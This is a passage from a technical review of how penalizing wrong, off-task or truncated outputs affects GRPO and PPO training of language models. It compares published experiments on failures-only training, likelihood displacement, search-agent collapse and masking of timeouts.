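| 21 | 5% | +0.185 | −1.265 |

Penalizing 12, the most likely output, makes all three alternatives more likely, and 14 gains 72% of the probability that 12 loses. Penalizing 21 makes only 12 more likely. The logit of 12 rises so much more than those of 14 and 15 that 14 and 15 lose probability, although the model sampled neither. In their analysis of negative learning, Wang and colleagues credit Ren and Sutherland with describing this shift toward favoured outputs, known as *squeezing*.

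Whether a penalty widens or narrows the range of a model's outputs depends on how probable the penalized token is. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by rescaling the advantages of the most or least probable fifth of the tokens in wrong answers. Stronger penalties on likely tokens raised the model's entropy, and stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it.

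Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, argue from the same softmax rule that penalties preserve the model's existing knowledge. Penalties barely change the probability of tokens the model is almost certain of, so it keeps ordinary grammar even when that grammar appears in wrong answers. The probability taken from a mistake goes to continuations that were already plausible. Once the model stops making mistakes on a prompt, the penalties for that prompt also stop.

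The argument is weaker for rare tokens and hard prompts. The formula behind it differentiates the sampled token's probability rather than its logarithm, which multiplies each change by that probability, so a rare token would barely change. But the training loss divides the probability by its value at sampling, which cancels the extra factor at the first update. On a prompt that the model never solves, it also keeps being penalized for its mistakes.

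### Text that right and wrong answers share

A wrong solution often contains correct text, such as the right equation at the start. Suppose several outputs in a mixed group open with the same passage, and every token has equal weight in the loss. From the totals derived earlier, the net push on the passage is

√(k(G − k)) · (share of right answers with the passage − share of wrong answers with it)

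Suppose two of eight answers in a group are right, and a correct equation opens one of the right answers and all six wrong ones. The net push on the equation is 3.46 × (0.5 − 1) = −1.73, where 0.5 and 1 are the shares of right and wrong answers that open with it, so the model becomes less likely to write it. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because in this group the model did worse after writing the equation. Training on failures alone has no positive updates from right answers to offset such penalties.

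### Training on failures alone

Despite this risk, Zhu and colleagues found that a model can learn a great deal from failures alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight outputs per problem. One version used only the wrong outputs, each with a weight of −1, and another used only the correct ones, each with a weight of +1. They measured *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and Pass@256 measures whether the model can find a solution at all in 256 tries.

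The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as percentages. The last row is the paper's own method, Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives correct outputs a reward of +0.1 and wrong ones a reward of −1.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
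| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Failures-only training came within a point of GRPO's accuracy without directly raising the probability of any correct answer. At k = 256, it only matched the untrained model on MATH and AMC23, and it led by two problems out of 30 on AIME 2025. There is stronger evidence that training only on successes reduces diversity. On MATH, the successes-only model fell below the untrained model from k = 4 onward and was 5.7 points behind at k = 256. Its entropy on test problems also dropped quickly, while failures-only training kept entropy close to its original level.

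Qwen3-4B has a mode for reasoning at length before answering, which Zhu and colleagues turned off for both training and testing. Training only on failures raised the model's accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with the mode on. GRPO reached 93.9%, and training only on successes did not improve accuracy. In this case, penalizing failures brought out an ability the model already had.

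The two one-sided methods push the model in the same direction on average, apart from the effects of output length and of several updates on one batch. With 0/1 rewards, weighting successes 0 and failures −1 is the same as subtracting a baseline of 1 from the reward, while weighting them +1 and 0 is the same as subtracting a baseline of 0. A constant baseline cancels from the average update. Weighted-REINFORCE corresponds to a baseline of about 0.91. The difference in diversity probably comes from the randomness of individual samples, as in the bandit experiments by Chung and colleagues, where lower baselines made policies settle on one action sooner.

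These runs also penalized groups in which every sample scored zero, which GRPO ignores, so they don't isolate the effect of GRPO's penalty on failures. Zhu and colleagues also had to switch normalization off, and they left out the small KL penalty used in their GRPO runs. Failures-only training got worse after hundreds of steps, while Weighted-REINFORCE did not, so even a small weight on successes seems to help keep training stable.

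### When correct answers become less likely

Penalizing wrong answers can also keep the correct answers in the same group from becoming more likely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) took questions with eight sampled answers each, some correct and some wrong, and made a single GRPO update on each question, resetting the model in between. They measured how much the log-likelihood of the correct answers changed. For many questions it barely rose, and for a sizeable share of those given to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it fell. They call this *lazy likelihood displacement*. Setting all negative advantages to zero usually made the log-likelihood of the correct answers rise much more, on many questions several times as much.

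The identity for GRPO's update explains when this happens. GRPO moves the model along S₁ − S₀, the average gradient of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. To first order, the average log-likelihood of the sampled right answers then changes in proportion to

|S₁|² − S₁ · S₀

The first term comes from rewarding the right answers and the second from penalizing the wrong ones. If the two gradients point in similar directions, S₁ · S₀ is positive and reduces the gain. If S₁ · S₀ exceeds |S₁|², the right answers become less likely. Deng and colleagues prove a related result for the model's last layer. There, a token in a wrong answer lowers the likelihood of right answers most when the model's internal state at that token resembles its state somewhere in a right answer and its prediction errors at the two points are also similar.

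A score based on this result identified many of the affected questions. For the DeepSeek model, half of the ten questions with the highest scores were also among the ten with the smallest gains, compared with 17.5% expected by chance. One penalized output had an answer that was almost right, and another had the correct answer in the wrong format. A third was a response to a question asking for the number of odd primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly, then left out 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. The tokens whose penalty did the most damage included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a correct solution also needs.

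Averaged over all outputs, though, S₁ points toward a higher solve rate and S₀ points the opposite way, so S₁ · S₀ is negative. Under plain gradient steps, penalizing wrong answers therefore doesn't generally make right ones less likely, but a single group of eight can differ a lot from the average. An optimizer such as Adam could add to the effect in a test of this kind. Its first step after a reset changes every parameter by about the same amount, so adding the failures' gradient can only reduce the first-order gain for the right answers.

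A larger gain in likelihood also doesn't guarantee better accuracy. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH without penalties, it averaged 39.84 on five benchmarks, compared with 41.14 for GRPO.

The paper's remedy, *negative token hidden reward* (NTHR), keeps the penalties but weakens them on selected tokens. It scores each token in a wrong answer by how much penalizing that token would lower the probability of the right answers in the group. If the score exceeds a threshold, NTHR multiplies the token's penalty by a factor below 1. In the single-update test, where that factor was 0, the correct answers gained more probability than under GRPO on every question. The table gives results from full training runs. Its last two columns separate the two smallest tests, AIME24 with 30 problems and AMC with 40, from the three larger ones.

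| Model | GRPO average | NTHR average | Extra problems solved, AIME24 and AMC | Average change, larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Ins | 11.72 | 12.66 | 1 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Ins | 26.96 | 28.48 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.14 | 41.94 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder data | 37.80 | 39.60 | 4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.88 | 36.30 | 6 | −1.2 |

NTHR has the higher average in every row, but the two largest gains come entirely from ten problems on the small tests. The evidence that NTHR protects the likelihood of correct answers is much stronger than the evidence that this improves accuracy.

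### Collapse in search agents

The same effect may be more damaging when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using a search engine. With plain GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 steps.

The likelihood of correct outputs began to fall well before the reward did. It was flat at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while the reward rose throughout. Then the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew and the reward fell. Shortly before the collapse, the model began to produce random, meaningless tokens.

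By step 140, about 60% of wrong outputs in this task opened with a search that returned the same documents as the search in a correct output. Suppose all correct outputs open with that search too. In groups with four right and four wrong outputs, the formula for shared passages gives the search an average net push of 4 × (1 − 0.6) = +1.6, compared with +4 if no wrong output shared it. The overlap weakens the push toward a good search but can't reverse it alone.

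The second condition in the study's theorem is that the wrong outputs have a low likelihood, which matters because unlikely tokens produce larger updates. Search results contain text that the model didn't write, and the model's responses became less likely with each round of searching. Lower likelihoods make the gradients from wrong outputs larger, which lowers the likelihoods further in what the researchers call a "death spiral".

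Deng and colleagues added a loss term, LLDS, that discourages any fall in the likelihood of outputs with a zero or positive advantage. It applies only when the likelihood of a whole search or answer has fallen, and only to the tokens responsible. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse of one 3B model from about step 200 to step 220. With a weight of 0.2, training was still stable at step 500. LLDS raised average accuracy over seven question-answering tests from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7B base model and from 39.6% to 48.3% for its instruction-tuned version.

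The GRPO scores come from an earlier project's best checkpoints before collapse, so much of the gain may reflect longer training. The success of LLDS also doesn't prove that penalties on shared text caused the collapse, because a term that limits falls in likelihood restrains the policy in general and could stabilize training whatever the cause. Other researchers have blamed differences between the software that generates outputs and the software that trains on them. PPO's relative stability on this task does fit the shared-text explanation, because its critic can credit a good search separately from the wrong answer that follows it.

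### Why the results differ between models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested whether failures-only training works outside Zhu and colleagues' setting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems and logic puzzles. They compared a baseline, DAPO (the GRPO variant with dynamic sampling), with one-sided versions that left out either the correct or the wrong outputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

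| Model and test | Before training | Both kinds | Failures only | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

On both sets of logic puzzles, training on failures alone produced no gain, while training on successes alone recovered more than half of the full gain. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to *model–task alignment*, meaning how well the model could already do the task, as measured by Pass@k. Their results don't fit this division perfectly, because Llama, which they class as weakly aligned with maths, gained slightly more on MATH500 from failures alone than from successes alone.

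The solve rate explains both the pattern and the exception. At a solve rate of p, the log-probability gradients of right and wrong answers average ∇p/p and −∇p/(1 − p). In a mixed group, right answers therefore contribute a fraction 1 − p of GRPO's average update, and wrong answers contribute the remaining p. At a solve rate of 1%, leaving out the right answers removes 99% of the average update. At Llama's 32.5% on MATH500, wrong answers contribute about a third. An optimizer such as Adam can rescale a small update, but it can't remove the noise from thousands of wrong answers that have little in common.

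This calculation applies to Wu and colleagues' version, which appears to keep group-relative advantages. Zhu and colleagues give every failure −1, so their average update is ∇p at any solve rate, and the difficulty on hard prompts is mainly noise. The two studies therefore tested different algorithms under the same name.

Tang and colleagues found large differences even among models that were all reasonably good at maths, so solve rates can't account for all of the variation. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Math on only successes or only failures raised the reward, though less than training on both. Either kind alone damaged the performance of a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning examples. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without reasoning when it was trained only on successes. When it was trained only on failures, its reward fluctuated without steady progress and it ended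 up producing garbled text. We would expect garbled text if penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens and no reward keeps the good ones likely.

Training only on successes also made responses shorter, while training only on failures made them longer. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards favour the most efficient path to an answer, while penalties don't encourage brevity. A simpler cause may be the stop token that ends every finished output. Penalizing wrong outputs makes that token less likely, and rewarding right ones makes it more likely.

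In the experiments that led to A3PO, Qwen2.5-7B-Math trained on both right and wrong answers did best on validation problems when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. A3PO instead increases the weight on unlikely tokens in right answers and likely tokens in wrong answers, then reduces this extra weight as training proceeds. With the same model, it averaged 40.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 36.3 for DAPO and 37.4 for Weighted-REINFORCE.

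A3PO and NTHR partly contradict each other. The model often assigns high probability to passages that appear in both right and wrong answers, so A3PO would penalize them more and NTHR less. Both papers report gains over their baselines. A3PO applies its extra penalties mainly early in training, and Tang and colleagues warn that keeping them on too long can lead to collapse. This is compatible with the concern behind NTHR that penalizing wrong answers can also suppress correct text.

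Penalties may also act differently when combined with rewards. Wang and colleagues checked whether penalties earlier in training had moved the model toward the final model's responses to new prompts. The penalties did so in a method that trains only on unwanted outputs. In GRPO and PPO, rewards moved the model toward those responses, while penalties worked against that movement. Wang and colleagues interpret this as sustaining exploration. It doesn't mean that penalties made the model less accurate, because a final response is one particular text and may be wrong. But it is a reason not to assume that penalties act the same way in GRPO as in a run that trains only on failures.

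### What this implies for off-task outputs

These experiments mostly concern failed attempts, so their implications for off-task outputs are inferred. Penalizing a paragraph about the weather should do little damage to correct reasoning, because it shares little text with a correct solution. Penalizing a sound solution that the parser can't read should do more damage, because it shares nearly all its text with correct answers. Deng and colleagues' example of a correct answer in the wrong format had one of the smallest gains in likelihood.

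Penalizing one output can lower the probability of another even when they share no text, because all outputs compete for probability. Take the earlier three-outcome policy, with 20% correct, 70% failed and 10% off-task outputs. A penalty of −1 on one failed sample raises the correct answer's log-probability by 0.36. The same penalty on an off-task sample lowers it by 0.24, because most of the benefit goes to the common failure. If the failures were 70 different outputs with 1% each, the off-task penalty would instead raise the correct answer's log-probability by 0.24. Penalizing off-task outputs is therefore riskiest when the model keeps repeating one wrong answer and the group contains no correct sample to raise the right answer's probability.

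Appropriate refusals use the same wording as inappropriate ones, which may be why refusals of unanswerable problems also became rare in the experiments by Song and colleagues.

Penalizing failed attempts can also make the model produce off-task outputs. Tang and colleagues observed this in the failures-only run that ended in garbled text, and the search agents produced meaningless tokens before they collapsed. A fixed penalty on all-zero groups carries the same risk, which GRPO avoids by ignoring those groups.

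## How can a sample be left out of the update instead of penalised?

A trainer can leave a sample out with a loss mask, which removes the sample's tokens from the update. The trainer must also decide whether the masked sample's reward still counts in the group's mean and standard deviation. If it does, the update still weakly discourages outputs of that kind. Excluding the reward removes this pressure, and in two sets of experiments that excluded it, more and more outputs reached the length limit.

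Samples are mostly left out when the trainer has cut them off. Every training run limits the number of tokens, and runs with agents, which act over many steps by calling tools, usually limit the steps or the time as well. An output that hits a limit normally has no final answer, so it scores 0. In a mixed group, the update then lowers the probability of what the model was doing at the cutoff, which may have been a sound derivation that was nearly finished. A time limit can also depend on things outside the model's control, such as how busy the servers are. But running too long is a fault if it happens often, and leaving these outputs out of the update removes the most direct way to train against it.

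### Three treatments of one timeout

Take a group of eight with three correct outputs, four failed attempts and one timeout. These are the GRPO advantages under three treatments:

| Treatment of the timeout | Each correct output | Each failed attempt | Timeout | Sum over the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Masked but counted | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 | +0.77 |
| Masked and not counted | +1.15 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 |

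The first row follows from the earlier formulas with k = 3 and G = 8. In the second row, the trainer computes the same advantages and then sets the timeout's advantage to 0, so the remaining advantages sum to 0.77. In the third row, the trainer drops the timeout before computing anything, which leaves seven outputs, three of them correct. This raises the mean reward from 0.375 to 0.43, so correct outputs are closer to the mean and failed attempts are further below it.

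The two kinds of mask differ more in lopsided groups. Suppose seven outputs are correct and one times out. If the timeout still counts toward the group's mean and standard deviation, each correct output gets an advantage of +0.38 and the update pushes no output down. If it doesn't count, all seven correct outputs get 0. Yang and colleagues created the first situation when they added artificial zeros to all-correct groups, which lowered the scores of their 4B model.

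Suppose one output is correct and the other seven time out. If the timeouts are included in the group, the correct output gets an advantage of +2.65. If they are left out, it is the only output in the group and its advantage is 0, so the trainer discards the only evidence that finishing leads to a reward.

### How much pressure against timeouts remains

Suppose the policy times out with probability m and its average reward is J, with timeouts scoring 0. To keep the algebra short, leave out the division by σ and use the exact average reward as the baseline. By the softmax result derived earlier, the average change of an outcome's logit is its probability times the difference between its own weight and the average weight, in units of the step size. For the timeout, this gives:

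- Scored 0: the timeout's weight is −J and the average weight is 0, so the logit changes by −mJ.
- Masked but counted: the timeout's weight is 0. Removing its share of −mJ raises the average weight from 0 to mJ, so the logit changes by m(0 − mJ) = −m²J.
- Masked and not counted: the baseline becomes J/(1 − m), the average reward of the outputs that finish. Their weights average to 0, so the logit doesn't change.

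With m = 0.1 and J = 0.2, the three changes are −0.02, −0.002 and 0. Using the mean of a group of eight multiplies the first two by the usual 7/8. The third is 0 in every group, because the advantages of the remaining outputs sum to zero.

Masking a timeout but counting it therefore keeps a fraction m of the original pressure. This fraction is a tenth when 10% of outputs time out and half when 50% do, so more of the pressure remains as timeouts become more common.

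A timeout's probability can change even when its logit doesn't, because the other logits change. The next table treats each kind of output as a single outcome and gives the first-order change in the log-probability of a timeout for two policies.

| Correct / failed / timeout | Scored 0 | Masked but counted | Masked and not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 70% / 10% | +0.048 | +0.075 | +0.078 |
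| 60% / 30% / 10% | −0.144 | −0.068 | −0.060 |

Under all three treatments, timeouts become more likely with the first policy and less likely with the second, for the same reasons as the off-task outputs in the earlier example. With either policy, masking timeouts leaves them more likely than scoring them 0 would.

### Reasons for masking in recent projects

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent that the company and the Agentica project trained from Qwen3-32B to resolve issues in real software repositories. The reward is 1 if the agent's changes pass selected tests and 0 otherwise. DAPO had introduced *overlong filtering*, which masks outputs that reach the length limit. DeepSWE extends this to *compact filtering*, which masks every trajectory (the agent's sequence of actions and observations) that reaches the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or 20 minutes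 of generation.

The first reason given for compact filtering concerns samples with a reward of 1 rather than 0. An agent can stumble on a correct fix early, fail to recognize it, and then edit unrelated files until it runs out of steps. If the tests still pass, the reward reinforces the aimless edits along with the fix. Together AI argues that this behaviour accumulates until training collapses, and that rewarding only deliberate submissions encourages the agent to test its work. In an ablation on Qwen3-14B, filtering prevented or delayed the collapse, though the announcement gives no numbers for this result.

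The second reason is that filtering reduces excessive thinking within each step and encourages reasoning across steps. As evidence, the average response became shorter during training while the number of steps rose. But this run used filtering, so we can't tell whether the same changes would have happened without it.

DeepSWE uses a leave-one-out baseline and does not divide by σ. Neither the announcement nor the model card, Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, specifies whether masked trajectories count in that baseline. Whether they count affects how strongly training still discourages running out of time.

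Developers disagree about whether incomplete trajectories should keep positive advantages. *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), a recipe for training search agents that handle images and text, includes trajectories cut short by a fatal error when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. It drops their advantage if it is negative and keeps it if it is positive, to learn from good exploration before the error. Under a 0/1 rule where every such trajectory scores 0, this is the same as masking the trajectories from the loss but counting them in the group statistics. The two methods differ only when the reward gives partial credit. In that case, *OpenSearch-VL* reinforces some incomplete work, which compact filtering never does.

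In *Video-o3*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about long videos by repeatedly selecting segments to inspect more closely. To avoid penalizing the model for exceeding the limit on turns or context, they mask any run that does so, a technique they took from the earlier Mini-o3. This is a case of masking but counting, because the mean and standard deviation still cover the whole group. They also divide the loss by the number of unmasked runs, which is seven instead of eight in the example group, so each remaining output gets a seventh more weight.

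*Video-o3* also discourages long searches through its reward. A correct answer earns a bonus, and each tool call beyond a reference number reduces that bonus by 5%. Training therefore favors finishing early, even though the update never penalizes an overrun directly. The ablations in the appendix test other parts of the method, so they don't show how much the mask contributes.

### Masking with a negative score

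*SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an ablation of the mask. The paper uses GRPO with groups of 16 to train agents that search the web and read pages. About 10% to 15% of trajectories were *void*: they produced no valid final answer only because they hit the token or turn limit. The trainer masks these out of the update but keeps their rewards in the group statistics. The paper's rationale is that training directly on incomplete trajectories would destabilize the update, while their rewards can still inform the comparison within the group.

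The table compares this with a version that treats void trajectories as ordinary negative examples.

| Test | Void trajectories masked | Void trajectories penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | 0.650 | 0.631 |
| GPQA | 0.475 | 0.457 |
| WebWalkerQA | 0.474 | 0.432 |
| GAIA | 0.510 | 0.497 |

Masking scored higher on all four tests. Each version has only one score per test, so run-to-run variation could account for some of the smaller gaps. The ablation doesn't include a version that leaves void trajectories out of the statistics, so it supports masking them but doesn't show that including them in the statistics helps.

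Counting void trajectories in the group's mean and standard deviation may do some harm, because a void trajectory scores −0.2 while a wrong answer in the correct format scores 0. In a group with 15 such wrong answers and one void trajectory, the void trajectory's advantage is −3.87, which the mask removes, and each wrong answer gets +0.26. The update then raises the probability of all 15 wrong answers and doesn't push down the probability of any trajectory. If every trajectory had a 12.5% chance of being void, 88% of groups of 16 would contain at least one. The wrong answers get a positive advantage only in groups where few or no answers are right. Scoring void trajectories 0 would avoid this problem.

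*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same side effect in training where over-long responses score −1. It corrects this by capping the advantage of every incorrect response at 0, which would leave nothing to update in the group above.

*SynPlanResearch-R1* penalises malformed tool calls instead of masking them. The trainer immediately ends the trajectory and applies a format penalty of 0.2. In an earlier version, the agent received the error message and could continue. The 8B model coped reasonably well with this, but after about 40 steps the 4B model often collapsed into producing many malformed calls. A designer can mask outputs cut off by the length limit and still penalise faults that the model could have avoided at any length.

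### When the policy learns to run out of room

The main drawback of masking is that the model may stop learning to finish its outputs. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) derives this for PPO, where the trainer can filter truncated outputs from the updates of the policy (the *actor*), the value model (the *critic*) or both. If it filters both, the critic learns to predict the average reward of completed outputs only.

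Let P be the probability that an output is complete, and let N be the sum, over all complete outputs, of probability times reward. The average reward given completion is then V = N/P. By the quotient rule, its gradient is

∇(N/P) = ∇N/P − (N/P) · ∇P/P

The first term is the average over completed outputs of reward times log-probability gradient. In the second, ∇P/P is the average log-probability gradient of completed outputs. Together they give

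∇V = average over completed outputs of (reward − V) · ∇ log π

The right-hand side is the expected update when the trainer filters both networks. The policy therefore maximizes its reward *given completion*, and this objective gives it no incentive to complete more often.

A policy that finishes 80% of its outputs on a prompt and gets half of those right has an overall reward of 0.4 and a reward given completion of 0.5. A policy that finishes only 20% of its outputs on the same prompt but gets 90% of those right has an overall reward of 0.18 and a reward given completion of 0.9. Training with both filters would favour the second policy, even though it answers correctly less than half as often.

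If the trainer filters only the actor, the critic still predicts J, the average reward of all outputs. The expected update over completed outputs then has a second term:

∇V + (V − J) · ∇ log P

The added term makes completion more likely whenever completed outputs score above the overall average. When truncated outputs score 0, this effect is equivalent to the −m²J pressure described earlier.

Zhou and colleagues tested all three options by training Qwen3.5-9B on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. With both networks filtered, the reward of completed outputs improved, but the share of truncated outputs rose towards 100%, so the overall reward stayed low. With no filter, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the actor gave the best overall reward, but truncation still spiked around step 160 and the reward dropped. In a second experiment, on maths problems with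 a limit of 8,192 tokens, filtering both networks increased truncation again and lowered training and test scores.

Filtering only the actor wasn't reliably better than using no filter. The table gives each run's best validation score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | No filter | Actor filtered |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCS (programming) | 12.90 | 13.91 |
| AIME24 (maths) | 64.06 | 60.73 |
| Search-R1 (questions with a search engine) | 39.48 | 41.74 |

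On the maths task, the run with the actor filter later collapsed. Two of the three FrontierCS runs with this filter also collapsed. The full EasyPPO method also changes how the critic learns, and none of its runs collapsed, but those changes can't be applied to GRPO, which has no critic.

### How far the PPO result applies to GRPO

The argument about the objective also applies to GRPO. If masked outputs are left out of the group mean, the mean reward of the completed outputs replaces the filtered critic. GRPO fits the derivation better than PPO in one respect, because it gives every token the advantage of the whole output, as the derivation assumes. PPO's critic makes a new prediction at each token, and Zhou and colleagues note that the identity for whole responses may not hold in that case. Dividing by σ again leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged, but dividing each output's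 loss by its length makes the match to the objective approximate, because completed outputs differ in length.

Masking truncated outputs but still counting them in the group mean corresponds to filtering only the actor, so it should still give the model some incentive to finish its outputs. The critic's instability is specific to PPO, so the repeated collapses in these experiments aren't evidence of how GRPO would behave.

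*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also provides direct evidence from group-relative training of a reasoning model, comparing the same three treatments of truncated outputs. When truncated outputs were masked and not counted, accuracy among completed outputs rose, but overall training accuracy kept falling and the truncated share increased steadily. Masking but counting them gave results between those of masking without counting and those of no mask. The formulas −mJ, −m²J and 0 predict this order.

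The report suggests that masking may have hurt accuracy by shrinking the effective batch, since truncated outputs no longer contribute. That could slow learning once truncation is common, but it doesn't explain why truncation rises. A plausible cause is that long solutions which finish just below the limit earn rewards, and the update makes similar solutions more likely, including some that run over. Because masking leaves those unpenalised, the average length can drift upwards.

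The same report found that scoring truncated outputs 0 did no lasting damage. Accuracy improved further in the second stage of training, even though these zeros had added noise in the first. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a fixed baseline, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered policy gradients is at most proportional to the share of truncated outputs. Masking therefore matters less when truncation is rare.

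### Masking only part of a failed trajectory

A trainer can penalize part of a trajectory and leave the rest out of the update. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into actions. In one example, a robot drops a hammer early on, then tries to pick it up again until its time runs out. GRPO penalizes the attempts to recover as much as the drop. The paper's method, Martingale GRPO, keeps the negative advantage up to the error and masks the actions after it. It doesn't change the group's advantages or the original division by length.

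The justification uses the fact that log-probability gradients average to zero. Once the robot can no longer succeed, its remaining actions can't affect the outcome, so their contributions to the update average to zero and add only noise. Masking them leaves the average update unchanged and can't increase its variance. The name refers to *martingales*, quantities whose expected next value equals their current value. The researchers use martingales to state this condition exactly.

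The proof requires the decision to stop to depend only on what has happened so far. In practice, a second model uses video of the entire failed attempt to place the boundary at the last visible error from which the robot didn't recover. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the boundary with hindsight can change the average update. The rule can also penalize successful recoveries while sparing failed ones. If the robot drops the hammer and never regains it, the mask protects its attempts to pick it up. But if it picks the hammer up and later misses the target, the last unrecovered error comes after the recovery, so the recovery gets a negative advantage.

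On seven simulated tasks, the average success rate after 40 updates was 68.64%, compared with 65.01% for standard GRPO. The success rate was higher than standard GRPO's on six of the seven tasks. Most of the gain came from starting conditions the robot hadn't trained on, where the average rose from 62.28% to 68.30%.

Masking part of each failure also reduces the total penalty, which could help by itself. Two alternatives to Martingale GRPO were used to test this on two tasks. One weakened the penalty equally on every action, by Martingale GRPO's average reduction. The other cut the penalty off at random points, drawn from the boundaries Martingale GRPO had used.

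| Penalty on failed attempts | Hammer task | Handover task |
|---|---|---|
| Full (standard GRPO) | 74.22% | 34.77% |
| Weakened equally on all actions | 77.73% | 40.62% |
| Cut off at a random point | 71.88% | 41.41% |
| Cut off after the last unrecovered error | 81.25% | 43.75% |

Weakening the penalty everywhere produced half of Martingale GRPO's improvement on the hammer task and about two thirds on the handover task. Martingale GRPO still had nine more successes in 256 test episodes on the hammer task and eight more on the handover task, but these differences are within the range of chance. The evidence for choosing the cut-off carefully is therefore weaker than the evidence for reducing the penalty on long failures.
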